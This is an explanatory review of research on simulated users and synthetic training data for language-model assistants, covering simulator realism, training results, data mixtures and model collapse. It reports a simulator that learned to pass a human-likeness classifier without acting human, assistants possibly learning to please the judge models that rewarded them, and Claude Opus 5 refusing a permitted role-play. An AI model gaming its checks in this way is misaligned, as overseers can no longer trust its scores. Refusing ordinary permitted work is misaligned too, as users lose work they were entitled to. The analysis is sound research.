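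GPT-6 Luna also pushed back for different reasons than real users did. After a challenge, it pushed back 21.1% of the time when a judge model rated the assistant correct and 48.8% of the time when it did not. For real users, the figures were 19.3% and 23.8%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while GPT-6 Luna, simulating that user, explained why it was wrong. GPT-6 Luna seems to behave like an expert checking facts, which would make it a poor test of whether an assistant gives in to a stubborn, mistaken user.

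GPT-6 Luna's apparent indifference to being challenged is less certain. After 21.2% of challenges, it complained that the assistant had misread its request, which the judge did not count as pushback. If all such complaints counted, it would react to a challenge about as strongly as people do. The judge is also related to the simulator, and no human labelled the messages under the study's definitions.

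### Too little spread

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether a whole simulated population varies as much as a real one, which none of the comparisons above does. They used "digital twins", models that imitate specific people. Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and spending. The researchers then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions, and measured 164 outcomes in all.

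The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.20. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. Adding hundreds of the person's other answers therefore barely improved accuracy, though it raised the correlation from 0.145 to about 0.20. The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they imitated. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

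*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) found a similar pattern in Turkey, using personas built from 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. With three models, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 40 to 56% of the human one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not help because the missing variation is between personas rather than within one persona's possible answers.

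In a separate test, groups of 40 personas each chose how to react to a scenario. On average, 69% picked the same option. When Özkan asked the model directly how the whole population would divide, it gave the most popular option only 36%. Both results came from the same model, so comparing them doesn't show which is closer to real people. In a simulation of a past national election, 88.0% of the simulated voters chose the largest party, which had actually won 42.6% of the vote. The personas did not include party preference, which made the task very hard, but a developer who trained on these voters would still have few examples of people who supported other parties.

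Simulated people also write less varied text than real ones. Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a month of attempts at Stanford to train HumanLM, a user simulator, on synthetic replies to Reddit posts. One post asked whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. The models agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time, while real users also mocked the post or analysed why Reddit had become so political.

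To measure the difference, Wu and Khatua used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate the average log-probability per token in the replies. Text from GPT-4o-mini, which a different company built, was about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own text. Human replies were much less predictable, and their predictability varied far more. Slang and typing errors may partly explain this, but the result fits the finding that different models resemble one another more than different people do.

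The predictability of synthetic replies could also have misled the researchers into thinking their training method worked, if they had looked only at synthetic data. They trained one simulator on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for resembling the reference reply. The reward rose steadily on synthetic data but barely moved on real data.

### Bringing simulators closer to people

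The simplest remedy is a better prompt, but the results are erratic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues asked for less politeness, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyan participants increased it by 8.6. Huang showed GPT-6 Luna real users' replies to similar challenges and endorsements, but it still pushed back as often when endorsed as when challenged. Telling the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown worked better,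 making it more sensitive to being challenged, mainly because it stopped correcting its own opinions.

Adversarial personas are deliberately difficult customers, such as impatient or incoherent ones. They make good stress tests because they lower the assistant's success rate. But *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) points out that researchers usually design them by hand rather than basing them on how real people behave. An assistant that fails with a furious customer has a real weakness, but the test doesn't measure how often such customers turn up.

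The same paper fits personas to human data. A program writes instructions for simulated customers, such as to leave the order number out of the first message. A language model repeatedly revises the program so that the resulting conversations resemble the 495 human ones from Zhou's study and cover their range. In τ-bench's shop, the average of D1 to D4 rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. In a blind test with only 16 annotators and 87 conversations, annotators judged the improved simulator to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the original simulator and 80.0% for real people.

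The paper's results on WildChat suggest that optimising for resemblance has limits. The classifier that guided the search gave the simulated users a 99% probability of being human, the same as it gave real users, but they averaged only 49.7 on D1 to D4, against 81.4 for people. The program had apparently learned to pass the classifier without learning most of the human behaviour.

Simulators can also be trained on human conversations. *MIMESIS* trains a small Qwen model on conversations in which users reported why they wrote each message, then rewards it for 13 realistic habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. On RealUserSim, a test based on WildChat users, the model scored 94.0 for fidelity, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. On τ-bench, the assistant's success rate with purpose-built simulators of this kind was within 10.3 points of its rate with humans, while with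 every off-the-shelf model it was at least 14.9 points away. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instead rewards a simulator for passing as the real user. A judge model found the resulting replies more convincing than those produced by a reward for similarity, but the paper still describes user simulation as difficult.

Training on human data does not guarantee a realistic customer in a new setting. The lowest score in Zhou's study, 46.9, went to a version of HumanLM designed to simulate people's opinions, not their purchases. A lower success rate for the assistant does not prove that a simulator is realistic either, because the assistant can also fail when the simulated customer loses track of its goal. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that user models trained on real conversations expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators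 hide. But UserLM-8B also lowered the assistant's success rate while scoring only 62.0 on the index, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its trouble following complex instructions.

Developers can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its results with a small human sample. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Even a few people can be informative, since Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of ten people is about as accurate as the average answer of their digital twins.

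A small sample gives only a rough correction, however. If an assistant succeeds in about 64% of 50 human conversations, the standard error is nearly seven points, which is larger than the difference between simulated and American customers in *Lost in Simulation*. The correction also depends on who is in the sample. In that study, a developer who tested only speakers of Standard American English would have concluded that the simulator needed no correction, and would have overestimated the assistant's success with AAVE speakers by more than ten points.

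## What models learn from simulated and from human data

A realistic simulated user may teach an assistant nothing new, and an unrealistic one may still give it useful practice, so researchers have to compare assistants trained with different simulated users to find out which training helps most. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) compared dialogue systems trained with several simulators by having crowd workers talk to them and by pairing each system with simulators it had not trained with.

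Two 2026 studies of large language models and simulated users seem to contradict each other. In one, simulated users helped only if they were modelled on real people's messages, but in the other, an assistant learned more from simulated users than from real people's recorded messages.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters played the user in four versions:

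- In plain role-play, the model follows an instruction to act as a human with a certain goal.
- With a real opening, the first message comes from a WildChat user and the model writes the rest.
- With a persona, the instruction also describes a manner, such as impatience.
- The fitted simulator is the same model after fine-tuning on what users wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Its conversations also begin with a real message.

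The fitted version follows the method of *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM-8B and found that it simulates users better than an assistant model asked to act as one.

Each simulated user had a goal taken from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise, and the assistant had to work out this goal from the messages. After at most five user messages, two judge models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the score was the reward for reinforcement learning.

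The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply every time.

| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
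| Fitted simulator, against plain role-play | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing model made no difference that people could detect, although the interval does not rule out a small benefit. Participants often described text from the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as personal and natural, and text from the assistant trained with the role-playing model as stiff and full of bullet points.

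The evidence on assistants trained with real openings or personas comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat, rather than from tests with people. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models that had no part in the training check it against about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) | Win rate over untrained (%) |
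|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Role-play with a persona | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fitted to WildChat users | 61.5 | 68.4 |

Adding a real opening message to plain role-play closes 3.0 points of its 7.9-point gap with the fitted simulator. Some of the fitted simulator's lead among the 283 people may therefore come from its real openings rather than from how it continued the conversation. Personas helped about as much as real openings. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings 51.0% of the time.

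A larger role-playing model did not help. With Qwen3-32B, the win rate over the untrained assistant was 63.3%, within the margin of error of the original 61.3%. With fitted simulators, the win rate rose with size, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model predicts people's messages more accurately if it is trained on such messages, but otherwise only becomes more fluent.

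WildBench probably overstates the fitted simulator's advantage, because its conversations come from the same website as that simulator's training data. This may be one reason the win rate is 68.4% on WildBench but only 58.1% among people.

The advantage also depends heavily on the task. Compared with plain role-play, the fitted simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. These tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends much more on whether the model can find it than on how it interacts with the user. The participants only did writing tasks, so 58.1% is probably too high for an assistant used mainly for coding.

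### Meeting a different simulator

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. They used a second fitted simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with other chatbots, only in the test. The table shows the judge models' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, with columns for how each assistant was trained.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Plain role-play | Real opening | Persona | Fitted |
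|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted, later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with plain role-play would see almost no difference between the trained assistants. In tests with the fitted simulators, the assistant trained on plain role-play falls about ten points behind. The gap between the assistants trained with the fitted simulator and those trained with real openings also widens as conversations get longer, because the fitted simulator's later messages are harder to handle.

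The researchers propose such cross-testing as a cheap substitute for testing with people. It ranks the assistants in the same order as the human study but greatly overstates the gains. Even with the fitted simulator as the user, plain role-play training raised the score by 12 points, while people noticed no improvement. The judge models that produced these scores also supplied the reward during training, so the assistants may partly have learned to produce responses that those models score highly.

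### PersonaForge and its simulated colleagues

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants for longer jobs that involve searching the web, running code and editing files. They first examined 16,000 real sessions with such assistants. In 75.9% of the sessions the user sent more than one message, and in 38.7% of these longer sessions the user corrected the assistant. They designed PersonaForge to reproduce this pattern.

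Each simulated conversation starts from a real request to a chatbot, drawn from WildChat or a similar collection. A model generates a person who might plausibly have sent the request, with an occupation, a personality type, a level of technical skill, a field of knowledge and a set of mutually consistent memories. For a question about Irish capital gains tax, it generated a finance manager who is planning an acquisition through an Irish company, has to compare taxes in Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong, and needs to know how to register with the Irish tax authority.

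The user simulator gets all of this, while the assistant gets only the messages. The simulator is told to write briefly, ask one question at a time, check the assistant's figures and correct its mistakes. The assistant actually runs its tools, so the simulated manager can complain about a total that is really wrong. Filters then remove conversations that loop or in which the simulated user starts doing the assistant's work, which often shows up as a message of more than 1,500 characters. About 6,300 conversations remain, with an average of 9.3 user messages each.

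The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on these conversations and, for comparison, another on the same amount of data built from their company's logs, in which the real users' messages were replayed as a fixed script. The test had 138 tasks, each scored on four criteria.

| Training data | Efficiency | Choice of tools | Task completion | Response quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
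| None | 74.0 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| Replayed real users | 72.5 | 88.5 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| PersonaForge | 76.5 | 89.1 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 80.3 |

A replayed user sends the same messages whatever the new assistant does. Suppose a shopper once wrote "no, the other order" because the assistant had opened the order for the belt instead of the one for the jacket. If a new assistant opens the jacket order at once, the next user message is still "no, the other order", and a student trained on the result learns from a conversation that makes no sense. This would explain why the largest gap, 8.5 points, is in task completion.

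Simulation alone did not significantly improve the model either. Training on a similar amount of APIGen-MT's simulated customer-service data lowered the overall score by 2.7 points, which could be chance, even though APIGen-MT had worked well on τ-bench. When the researchers invented the persona first and the request afterwards, the trained model scored only 1.2 points higher than the untrained one, which was not significant. Starting from a real request seems to matter here, as it did for Suh and colleagues.

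The test has a serious weakness because Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user instead of a real person, and a model of the same family generated the training data. The tasks also follow the design of the training conversations, with details that come out gradually. In one task, the assistant has to notice that the user states a mortgage rate of 3.95% while the contract implies 4.35%.

Lv and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.5 play the user instead of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's own score as an assistant dropped from 88.2% to 79.7%, so it had clearly benefited from talking to itself. The models trained on PersonaForge kept their scores for task completion but did worse relative to their untrained versions on response quality and choice of tools. The ranking of the systems did not change, but some of the 4.1-point gain probably depends on which model plays the user.

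The judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is less of a concern, because on 60 conversations it agreed with three human experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which doesn't use a judge model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained on the same data with a lighter method improved from 63.0% to 65.3%. The researchers report no such result for the replayed logs, so this is some evidence for PersonaForge but doesn't show that it beats human data.

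### How both results can hold

A useful simulated user may need both to react to the assistant and to resemble a person. Plain role-play reacts but doesn't sound much like a person, while a replayed log has a real person's words but can't react. PersonaForge's users react, and they take their requests and the brevity of their messages from real people. The simulator fitted to WildChat both reacts and resembles a person. On this reading, each study compared a user that had at least some of both qualities with one that lacked one of them, and the user with both did better each time.

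Suh and colleagues also trained the assistant on recorded WildChat conversations, without a simulator, and it met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements. That is almost as good as the 61.5% it reached with the fitted simulator and better than its score with any role-playing users. This differs from PersonaForge, where training on recorded conversations gave worse results than training with role-playing users.

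The two teams used their recordings differently, though. Suh and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the assistant write one new reply, which judge models scored immediately. Every human message in the recording still followed the reply that had prompted it, so the mismatch in the jacket and belt example did not arise. WildBench uses the same format, so it favours an assistant trained this way. PersonaForge's test requires an assistant to draw information out of someone over many turns, so it favours training with a user who reacts.

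The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the one trained on recordings when tested with each of the five simulators, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. For ordinary chat, a reacting user therefore seems to add little to real human text. It may add much more when the assistant works with tools, since one different step early on can make the rest of a recording irrelevant. But PersonaForge's replayed logs also contained different tasks from its simulated conversations, so the 4.7-point difference between them does not measure the effect of reaction alone.

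To separate the two ingredients, researchers would have to train four copies of the same assistant, using the same opening requests, number of conversations and training method:

| Who writes the user's messages | The user reacts | The user follows a script |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator fitted to real people | It talks to the assistant in training | Its messages to another assistant, replayed |
| A role-playing model | It talks to the assistant in training | Its messages to another assistant, replayed |

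Comparing the columns would show the value of reacting, because the same simulator writes the messages in both, and comparing the rows would show the value of resembling people. Real people would then have to test all four trained assistants and the untrained one on both writing and tool tasks. Fitting a simulator for tool tasks would be the hard part, because there are few recordings of people doing such tasks, and Suh and colleagues expect a simulator trained on WildChat to struggle with τ-bench's long instructions.

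### Transfer to unfamiliar users

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested simulation-trained assistants with human users. They built eight environments in which an assistant completes a task by talking with a user, such as booking a trip, handling τ-bench's customer requests, guessing what the user is thinking of or changing the user's mind. They trained small Qwen3 models in five of the environments, first on conversations in which GPT-4o played both user and assistant, then by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the user. When GPT-4o played the user in testing, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.29 to 0.53.

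People replaced GPT-4o as the models' partner in two guessing games. When the models had to guess a secret object or event, the smaller model's score rose from 0.61 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with people, and the larger model's rose from 0.56 to 0.78. When they had to guess the hidden twist in a story, the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Unlike in τ-bench, people were easier partners than GPT-4o because they treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints, while GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe".

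These results show that the trained models could cope with people, but they don't show that the training helped. Qian and colleagues did not have people play with an untrained model, which might have benefited just as much from the hints.

*MIMESIS*, the simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic habits, has had a broader test, but only with simulated users. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in UserRL's environments with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, then tested it with nine simulated users not used in training. Qwen3-8B's average score across the nine was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. Training with MIMESIS led to a higher score than training with GPT-5.5 for every test user, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

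Training that also used advice on each reply raised the average to 31.1. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, such as what it still needs. After the conversation, another model uses these thoughts and the user's next message to write advice on each reply. Training then more strongly reinforces the words in the reply that the assistant would have been more likely to produce if given the advice. Once trained, the assistant works without the advice.

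The scores for individual environments cast doubt on realism as the main cause of MIMESIS's lead. The largest relative gain was in a game about finding a hidden rule for numbers, where the average rose from 6.3 with GPT-5.5 as the training partner to 20.5 with MIMESIS. There is no obvious reason a more lifelike customer would help with that game. On τ-bench's customer requests, where realism should help, the average rose only from 14.1 to 15.6, and on travel bookings from 13.3 to 13.8.

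Most of the total improvement, 7.6 of 11.0 points, came from training with GPT-5.5, an ordinary role-playing model. This may not contradict the human study, in which plain role-play achieved nothing, because all nine test users here were models. The cross-tests by Suh and colleagues also showed large gains from role-play that disappeared when people did the testing. Models can be odd test users in other ways. For example, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person the assistant was supposed to persuade, so every assistant scored zero in that environment.

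### Labels and sentence structure

Many models only label text. For such models, Lago and colleagues compared human and synthetic training data on four tasks. They used single models, without simulating agents, to generate both the synthetic text and its labels. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on this data and tested it on text written and labeled by people.

| Task | Score with synthetic data, by generator | Score with human data |
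|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, five levels | 38.3–43.0 | 58.1 |
| Emotions in tweets, several per tweet | 26.4–40.8 | 59.0 |
| Parts of speech | 71.9–82.2 | 93.0 |
| Grammatical structure of sentences | 8.5–24.9 | 93.2 |

Models trained on human data scored much higher on all four tasks. Even a random third of the human data gave better results on every task than any complete synthetic dataset. Part of this advantage may come from the human training and test examples following the same guidelines. But human data also gave better results when the sentiment models were tested on reviews from a different source, Yelp, with a score of 57.1 compared with 44.1 for synthetic data.

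To see what was wrong with the synthetic examples, Lago and colleagues followed each one through training. An example's confidence is the average probability that the student gives to its label y, given its text x, over T points in training:

γ = (1/T) Σ pₜ(y | x)

A high value means the example is easy to learn. They also recorded how much the probability varied and how often the student's answer matched the label. In the two subjective tasks, sentiment and emotion, most synthetic datasets were easier than the human ones. Gemma 3 27B produced hardly any difficult examples for the emotion task. A model asked for an angry tweet probably writes one that is clearly angry, whereas people's tweets are often ambiguous, and two readers may label them differently.

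The grammar data, by contrast, failed because its labels were too often wrong or inconsistent for a student model to learn much from them. The models that generated them often produced invalid sentence structures, and the researchers had to repair about 28% of the links between words.

Training on only the third of Qwen's emotion data that the student most often got right raised the score from 40.8 to 49.0, still ten points below human data. Larger generators might also do better, since those in the table had at most 12 billion parameters. The loss is not inevitable, even for subjective labels, since models learned emotions almost as well from the synthetic YouTube comments of Tripto and colleagues as from human ones. But Lago and colleagues chose datasets on which annotators mostly agree, and they warn that synthetic labels may miss the nuances of human judgment on subjective tasks.

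### Contributions by task type

The gains in the table are in each study's own units, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Task | From simulated or synthetic data | From human data | Tested by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with a chat assistant | Plain role-play: no detectable gain | Simulator fitted to real messages: 58.1% win rate over the untrained assistant | People | Suh and colleagues |
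| Mathematics and coding in chat | Plain role-play: about as good as the fitted simulator | Fitting the simulator: no significant gain over role-play | Judge models | Suh and colleagues |
| Long tasks with tools | Simulated users with real opening requests: +4.1 points | Replayed logs: −0.6 points | A simulated user and a judge model | Lv and colleagues |
| Games, bookings and customer requests | GPT-5.5 as the user: +7.6 points | Simulator trained on human conversations: a further 3.4 points | Nine simulated users | Phan and colleagues |
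| Guessing games | Trained models did better with people than with GPT-4o, but no untrained model took part | Not tested | People | Qian and colleagues |
| Sentiment and emotion labels | At best 43.0 and 40.8 | 58.1 and 59.0 | Human-annotated test sets | Lago and colleagues |
| Parts of speech and sentence structure | At best 82.2 and 24.9 | 93.0 and 93.2 | Human-annotated test sets | Lago and colleagues |

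## What happens when the two are mixed

Developers can usually train on both human and synthetic data. The right mixture depends on whether they train once or repeatedly. In a single round, synthetic examples help if they add something the human examples lack. Over repeated rounds, each model generates part of the next model's training data, so small errors can build up. Nearly all the experiments on mixing use synthetic data from a single model rather than multi-agent simulations.

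### Replacing human examples with synthetic ones

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human training examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number constant. They used eight datasets, four for judging whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a text. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each text along with three human examples, and it generated a new claim with its label or a new question with its answer. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on each mixture and tested it on the dataset's human-annotated test set.

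The table shows BLEU scores for the question datasets. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the correct one.

| Synthetic share | CoQA | FairytaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

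Up to 90%, the losses are mostly small and irregular. Replacing the last tenth costs between 4.6 and 26.3 points.

Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last few percent, using 5,000 training examples for most datasets. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the student. On the four question datasets, scores rose in all 12 runs, by an average of 2.1 points on QAConv to 19.2 on CoQA. The "purely synthetic" sets also had some human guidance, because each prompt contained human examples. Ashok and May also told GPT-3.5 which label each claim should have, because otherwise about 90% of the claims it wrote were true.

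Part of the benefit seems to come from learning the expected format. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did, and BLEU penalises extra words. On a measure that apparently counts answers containing the correct one, CoQA's score was 58.2 at both 90% and 100% synthetic data. The student may have given the right answer just as often, but with more text around it. Format can't explain the whole benefit, because the same measure fell from 71.8 to 61.2 on ROPES.

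A few human examples also seem to help much less when the test comes from a different dataset. Ashok and May trained a model on two fact-checking datasets, WANLI and SciFact, and tested it on a third, FEVER. Accuracy fell steadily from 83.0% with human data to 76.0% with synthetic data, with no unusually large drop when the last quarter of the human data was replaced. The first hundred or so human examples may mostly teach a model the conventions of one dataset, which is most useful to developers whose users resemble the people in that dataset.

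Lack of variety does not explain why synthetic data gave weaker results. On five of the eight datasets, the synthetic claims or questions contained fewer duplicates than the human ones. In FEVER, duplicates made up 5.5% of the synthetic claims and 20.3% of the human claims. But GPT-3.5 copied more of its wording from the source text than people did.

### The price of a human example

To estimate how many synthetic examples one human example is worth, Ashok and May first trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

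y = a₀ + a₁ log x,

where x is the number of examples and y is the student's score. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score and read off the curve how many more synthetic examples would have achieved it. They repeated this for synthetic sets of several sizes, which gives a mean and a median for each dataset.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples matching 200 human ones, mean | Median | Per human example, mean | Median |
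|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairytaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 1,410 | 185 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 88 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 87 | 30 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | 6 | 1.2 |

These rates also give a break-even price. If S synthetic examples match 200 human ones, human examples are the cheaper way to improve the student as long as

price of a human example / price of a synthetic example < S / 200.

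On WANLI, a human example is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. The paper mistakenly reverses the comparison, with the synthetic example costing 73 times as much as the human one. On FEVER, going by the median, a human example is worth buying only if its price is nearly the same as that of a synthetic one.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a hate-speech label from a person cost about 83 times as much as one from GPT-5.2. At that ratio, human examples would be barely worth the money on WANLI and not worth it on FEVER. Paying a person to write a claim as well as label it would cost more than paying for the label alone, which probably makes synthetic data better value on WANLI too.

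The rates are rough. Once a student has nearly stopped improving, the curve is almost flat, so a tiny difference in score corresponds to an enormous number of examples. This probably happened with FairytaleQA, and Ashok and May advise against taking its figures literally. The rates also apply only to the first 200 human examples, and the next 200 would presumably add less. GPT-3 drafted WANLI's "human" examples and people then revised and labelled them, so the ratio of 88 to 1 mainly reflects the value of human correction rather than human writing.

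### Later experiments with fixed and growing datasets

Later studies found that synthetic data harms performance even at well below 90% of the mixture. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on fixed-size datasets. Performance fell gradually as the synthetic share rose, even when the synthetic examples made the dataset more diverse.

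In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models, which are older open models, on data in which 0 to 50% of the examples were written by the models themselves. They did not filter out mistakes. At 50%, the score of the model with 6.9 billion parameters dropped from 24.1% to 14.2% on school mathematics. It fell less on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a text, from 68.2 to 60.3.

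Du and colleagues conclude that a share of up to 20% is safe and that larger models tolerate more. The exact limits are not very reliable, because the paper's figures conflict. For mathematics with a 30% share, it reports an accuracy of 19.3% in one place and 23.8% in another. Its formula for the safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, but the text gives 27%. The broader result is plausible, since a weak model trained on its own unchecked mathematics will learn its own mistakes. Ashok and May's student models instead learned from a different model, which wrote about texts it was given.

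In all these experiments, every synthetic example replaces a human one. A developer would normally keep all the human data and add synthetic data to it, and the evidence for doing that is much more favourable. Most of that evidence comes from pretraining, where the human data is ordinary, unannotated web text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used a model to produce two kinds of synthetic data, rephrased web pages and textbook chapters written from keywords. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss (prediction error on held-out text) five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks alone were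 clearly worse, and so was a mixture with two thirds textbooks. Rephrased pages are still based on human documents, which may be why they were safer in large amounts.

The web text in that study was unfiltered, so some of the gain could come from cleaning up bad pages. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a stronger baseline of only high-quality web text. Adding rewritten pages still raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.3 points, but training on synthetic text alone was worse than training on the best raw text.

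The best share of synthetic text may grow with the size of the model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that it was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. However, 25% was the largest share tested on the bigger model, so the optimum could be higher. The paper's explanation is that web text is better than synthetic text, but a model learns less from it with each repetition, so at some point a new synthetic page is more useful than repeating a web page the model has already seen.

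### Mixtures with multi-agent data

Experiments that mix human data with data from several agents are rare, and none of those described here varies the proportion of each. *EMSDialog* (2026) tests a single mixture. Its dialogues between ambulance crews, patients and bystanders are based on 4,417 real reports from an American ambulance service, each labelled with one of 43 treatment protocols. One agent plans the topics, a second writes the whole dialogue and a third makes it sound more natural, while programs check that the medical facts match the report. Each agent handles a stage of the writing, so no agent plays the patient and reacts to another playing the medic.

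The researchers also had 149 real dialogues. They used 89 for training and kept the other 60 to test whether a model could name the right protocol.

| Model and training data | Correct protocol (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 89 real dialogues | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4,417 simulated dialogues | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, both | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (the generator), no extra training | 80.6 |

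The real dialogues make up only 2% of the mixture and add 4.3 points, much as 125 human examples helped Ashok and May's students. With 60 test dialogues, that gain amounts to only two or three dialogues, but the researchers found a similar one (78.9% against 83.6%) with a different training method. The evidence for using several agents is weaker. Training on dialogues that the same generator wrote from a single detailed prompt gave 76.0%, which is lower than the three-agent result by about one test dialogue.

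### Training repeatedly on one's own output

Model collapse is the loss of quality and rare content when models train repeatedly on model output. The simplest case to calculate is a "model" that is just a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ².

Suppose the model draws n samples x₁, …, xₙ from the true curve and fits a new curve to them. The new mean is the sample average x̄, and the new variance is the average squared distance from x̄, which can be split into two parts:

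(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first part equals σ² and the second equals σ²/n. The fitted variance is therefore too small, with an expected value of (1 − 1/n)σ². If the next model fits a curve to n samples from this one, the same thing happens again, and after t rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ².

With n = 100, only 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. Dividing by n − 1, the usual statistical correction, keeps the average variance over many runs constant, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run and grows in a few rare ones.

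The same arithmetic applies to rare content. If 1% of a shop's customers return a gift that somebody else bought, a sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such customer. If the sample contains none, a model that only copies its frequencies would never produce one, and neither would any later model trained only on that model's output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a fully synthetic loop eventually produces only one outcome.

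With a million samples per round, however, the bell curve would lose only about 0.01% of its variance in 100 rounds. Real models can fail much sooner for other reasons. Shi, Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained an image model on its own pictures in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025). The pictures formed tight clusters, and after several rounds the model could only copy its training images, even though the overall range of the pictures had hardly changed.

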